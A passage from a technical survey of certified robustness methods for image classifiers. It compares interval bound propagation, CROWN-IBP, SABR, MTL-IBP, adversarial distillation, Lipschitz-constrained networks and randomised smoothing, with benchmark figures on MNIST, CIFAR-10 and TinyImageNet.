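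The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training using seven attack steps, and 120 with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. IBP took a little over twice as long as ordinary training, while WRM takes five to ten times as long.

Gowal and colleagues begin training with $\varepsilon = 0$ and the ordinary loss, then slowly raise $\varepsilon$ and shift weight to the bound. Starting with the full perturbation doesn't work because the early bounds are too loose to learn from. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ they cut the best certified error from 19.3% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ from 78.2% to 68.0%. They also trained the first network with a non-trivial certificate on ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified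 error was 93.9%, though, and its error on unaltered images was 84%, compared with 49% for ordinary training.

### Why such a loose bound trains well

Part of the answer is that the network adapts to the bound. In the two-unit network above, interval arithmetic gave a bound of $-1.5$ when the true value was 0.5, because $x_2$ enters the two units with opposite signs. If training removes $x_2$ from both units, each unit is at most 1 and the interval bound becomes 0.5, which is exact. The network is no more robust than before, but the crudest method can now prove its robustness. However, the network can no longer use $x_2$, which suggests why certified networks are less accurate.

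Gowal and colleagues measured the same adaptation in real networks. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP alone certified an error of at most 8.21%, and an exact solver lowered this bound only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, the solver lowered the bound from 68.4% to 68.0% at radius $8/255$, and from 55.9% to 50.0% at $2/255$.

This still doesn't explain why tighter bounds do worse. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network on several relaxations and certified it at 0.3. IBP reached 86.8% certified accuracy, the relaxation that Wong and Kolter use reached 69.8%, and CROWN, a tighter linear relaxation, reached 70.2%. If one bound is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for it provably certify at least as many images, so the problem must be in finding those weights.

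Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. First, some of them make the training loss jump. CROWN, for example, bounds each undecided ReLU from below with a line. It uses the line 0 if the unit's input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the line $z$ otherwise. If the range runs from $-1$ to $u$, the lower bound at $z = -1$ drops from 0 to $-1$ as $u$ passes 1, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Second, other relaxations avoid jumps but are so sensitive to small changes in the weights that the gradient is a poor guide for updating them. IBP has neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues found that modifying the tighter relaxations to remove one defect often made another worse.

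### Mixing bounds with attacks

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals, which take little compute, for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation only for the final scores. It usually shifts back to plain IBP as training goes on. In the example with classes A and B, CROWN-IBP replaces $h_2$ with the line $(x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.3)/2$. The terms in $x_2$ then cancel, which gives the exact bound $1.5x_1 - 0.15 \ge 1.2$.

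SABR, from 2023, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole perturbation set. An attack searches for a bad input, and IBP then bounds the loss over a box around that input, with a radius that is a fraction of the original. If the attack finds the worst corner in the example, a box of radius 0.01 centred on $(0.91, 0.59)$ gives a margin of 1.2, which is again exact. If the attack picks the wrong place, the box would not contain the worst input.

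MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, adds the two kinds of loss directly:

$$\ell_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta; x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \alpha\,\bar\ell_{\text{IBP}}(\theta; x, y).$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the input an attack finds, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives adversarial training, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives IBP. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a successful attack, the loss in the example is $0.9 \times 0.263 + 0.1 \times 0.341 = 0.271$.

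Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier provides the proof after training, and training only has to produce a network on which the verifier succeeds. Researchers have in effect given up a guaranteed training objective to get better networks, and have moved much of the computation from training to verification.

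### CTBench and the effect of equal tuning

Each new method seemed to beat the last, often because its inventors had tuned it more carefully. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one code library, corrected errors in earlier code's batch normalisation, and tuned every method in the same way. Nearly all the methods improved, and the older ones narrowed the gap. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified error was 8% higher than that of the best newer methods in the published results, but 2.5% higher after equal tuning.

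The six certified methods failed largely on the same images. At a perturbation size of 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images could not be certified for any of the six networks. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Some digits therefore seem hard for certified training, whichever loss it uses.

The best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 93.95% at a maximum-norm distance of 0.3. The maximum norm of a perturbation never exceeds its Euclidean norm, so the certified images are also safe at a Euclidean distance of 0.3. Against an adversary with an average Euclidean budget, the error rate on the test set is then at most $6.05\% + 0.0025/0.09 = 8.8\%$ for $\sqrt\rho = 0.05$. The robust surrogate would have to certify a worst-case average cross-entropy loss of 0.061 to give the same guarantee.

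### Trade-off curves instead of single scores

Every certified method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy, so comparing two methods at one setting each can make either look better. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen and colleagues compare the whole trade-off curves. They automatically searched 300 settings per method and benchmark on a standard seven-layer convolutional network, using quick incomplete proofs to estimate certified accuracy. They kept the settings where neither accuracy could rise without the other falling, and checked a selection of those with α,β-CROWN.

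The table gives each method's accuracy on unaltered images, followed by its certified accuracy. The paper lists two settings for each method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, $2/255$ | CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | TinyImageNet, $1/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
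| SABR (2023) | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Ordinary training of the same architecture reaches 91.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 48.0% on TinyImageNet.

At the smaller distances, the newer methods are clearly better. SABR tends to do best when accuracy on unaltered images matters more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy matters more. Still, some of the apparent progress came from tuning. CROWN-IBP had scored 67.6% and 57.1% at $2/255$ in CTBench, far below its figures here, partly because later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one. That shift turned out to be among the most important settings.

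Certified accuracy at $8/255$ has improved little since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues certified 32%. All four methods contribute to the best combined curve, and their certified accuracies in the table lie within one percentage point of each other. Better proofs would hardly help, since the MTL-IBP network in CTBench had 36.0% accuracy under attack and 35.4% with a certificate. The problem is that the networks themselves misclassify almost half of the unaltered images. Mao and colleagues partly explain this. At small distances, the best networks were those whose weights the training had constrained least. At large distances that pattern did not hold, and loosening the constraints could lower certified accuracy.

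All the figures in the table are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they instead chose settings using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the resulting curves were worse throughout at $2/255$ and almost throughout at $8/255$. Differences of half a point mean little, since repeated training runs varied by about that much.

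Verification took far longer than training. For the MTL-IBP networks at $2/255$, α,β-CROWN averaged 47 seconds per image, or about 131 hours for one network's 10,000 test images. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total for the whole curve from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 hours to 227 for SABR. The curves hardly changed, although certified accuracies were slightly lower and a few settings dropped out. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but their figures give a factor of six or seven. They recommend that the field aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep raising time limits to gain a few more proofs.

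### Learning from a robust teacher

The attack part of the loss can also take its targets from another network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) first trains a teacher on attacks alone, then trains a student of the same design. The student's loss is like that of MTL-IBP, except that on attacked images the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image. With the correct label as the target, the loss would keep falling as the correct class's score rose further above the others, but with the teacher's probabilities it is lowest at a finite difference. If the teacher gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal difference between the student's scores is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

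On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, the teacher had 88.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 72.4% under AutoAttack, but its certified accuracy was near zero. The student had 79.2% accuracy on unaltered images, 68.4% under AutoAttack, and 65.1% certified accuracy. At $8/255$, the student's certified accuracy was 35.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was almost 20 points below the teacher's.

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks on every benchmark they tried, but they compare mostly with the CTBench figures. Their lead over the more thoroughly tuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues is about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network is ahead, with 30.7% against 28.2% for the distilled network. Distillation may still be a good idea, as nobody has yet tuned it as thoroughly.

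### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

At $8/255$, SortNet, an older network of a different kind, does better than all of these. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, it has a certified accuracy of 40.4% and an accuracy of 54.8% on unaltered images. By design, none of its scores can change by more than the maximum norm of the perturbation. A unit that outputs $\|x - w\|_\infty$, the largest difference between its input and a stored vector $w$, has this property, and so does any stack of such units.

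The basic certificate then requires only one ordinary evaluation and a subtraction, with no search or time limit. If the highest score is 0.9 and the next is 0.3, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the first and raise the second by at most $\varepsilon$ each, so the prediction is safe below $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The guarantee is deterministic and holds for every input.

The restriction on the units reduces accuracy elsewhere. At $2/255$, SortNet certifies 56.9% of CIFAR-10 images, eight percentage points fewer than the distilled student does, and on TinyImageNet it certifies 18.2%. LipNeXt applies the same idea to Euclidean distances, in networks far larger than any that complete verifiers have handled.

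### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, works with almost any network because it never looks inside. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a large majority cannot suddenly disappear. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise, the answer stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

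$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is 0.58.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so one estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. Suppose the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.993 and the certified distance is 0.62. With the same result on 100,000 copies, $p$ is at least 0.99993 and the distance is 0.95. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a billion evaluations. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, not to the network alone, so each prediction in use also needs many evaluations.

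Jovanović and colleagues note that smoothing scales to larger networks than convex relaxations do, but requires too much extra computation per prediction for some applications. A larger $\sigma$ also certifies longer distances only if the network can still recognise images through the noise. Mao and colleagues warn that published smoothing results differ in architecture, training, tuning and type of noise, so comparisons between them may be as unreliable as those in certified training were before CTBench.
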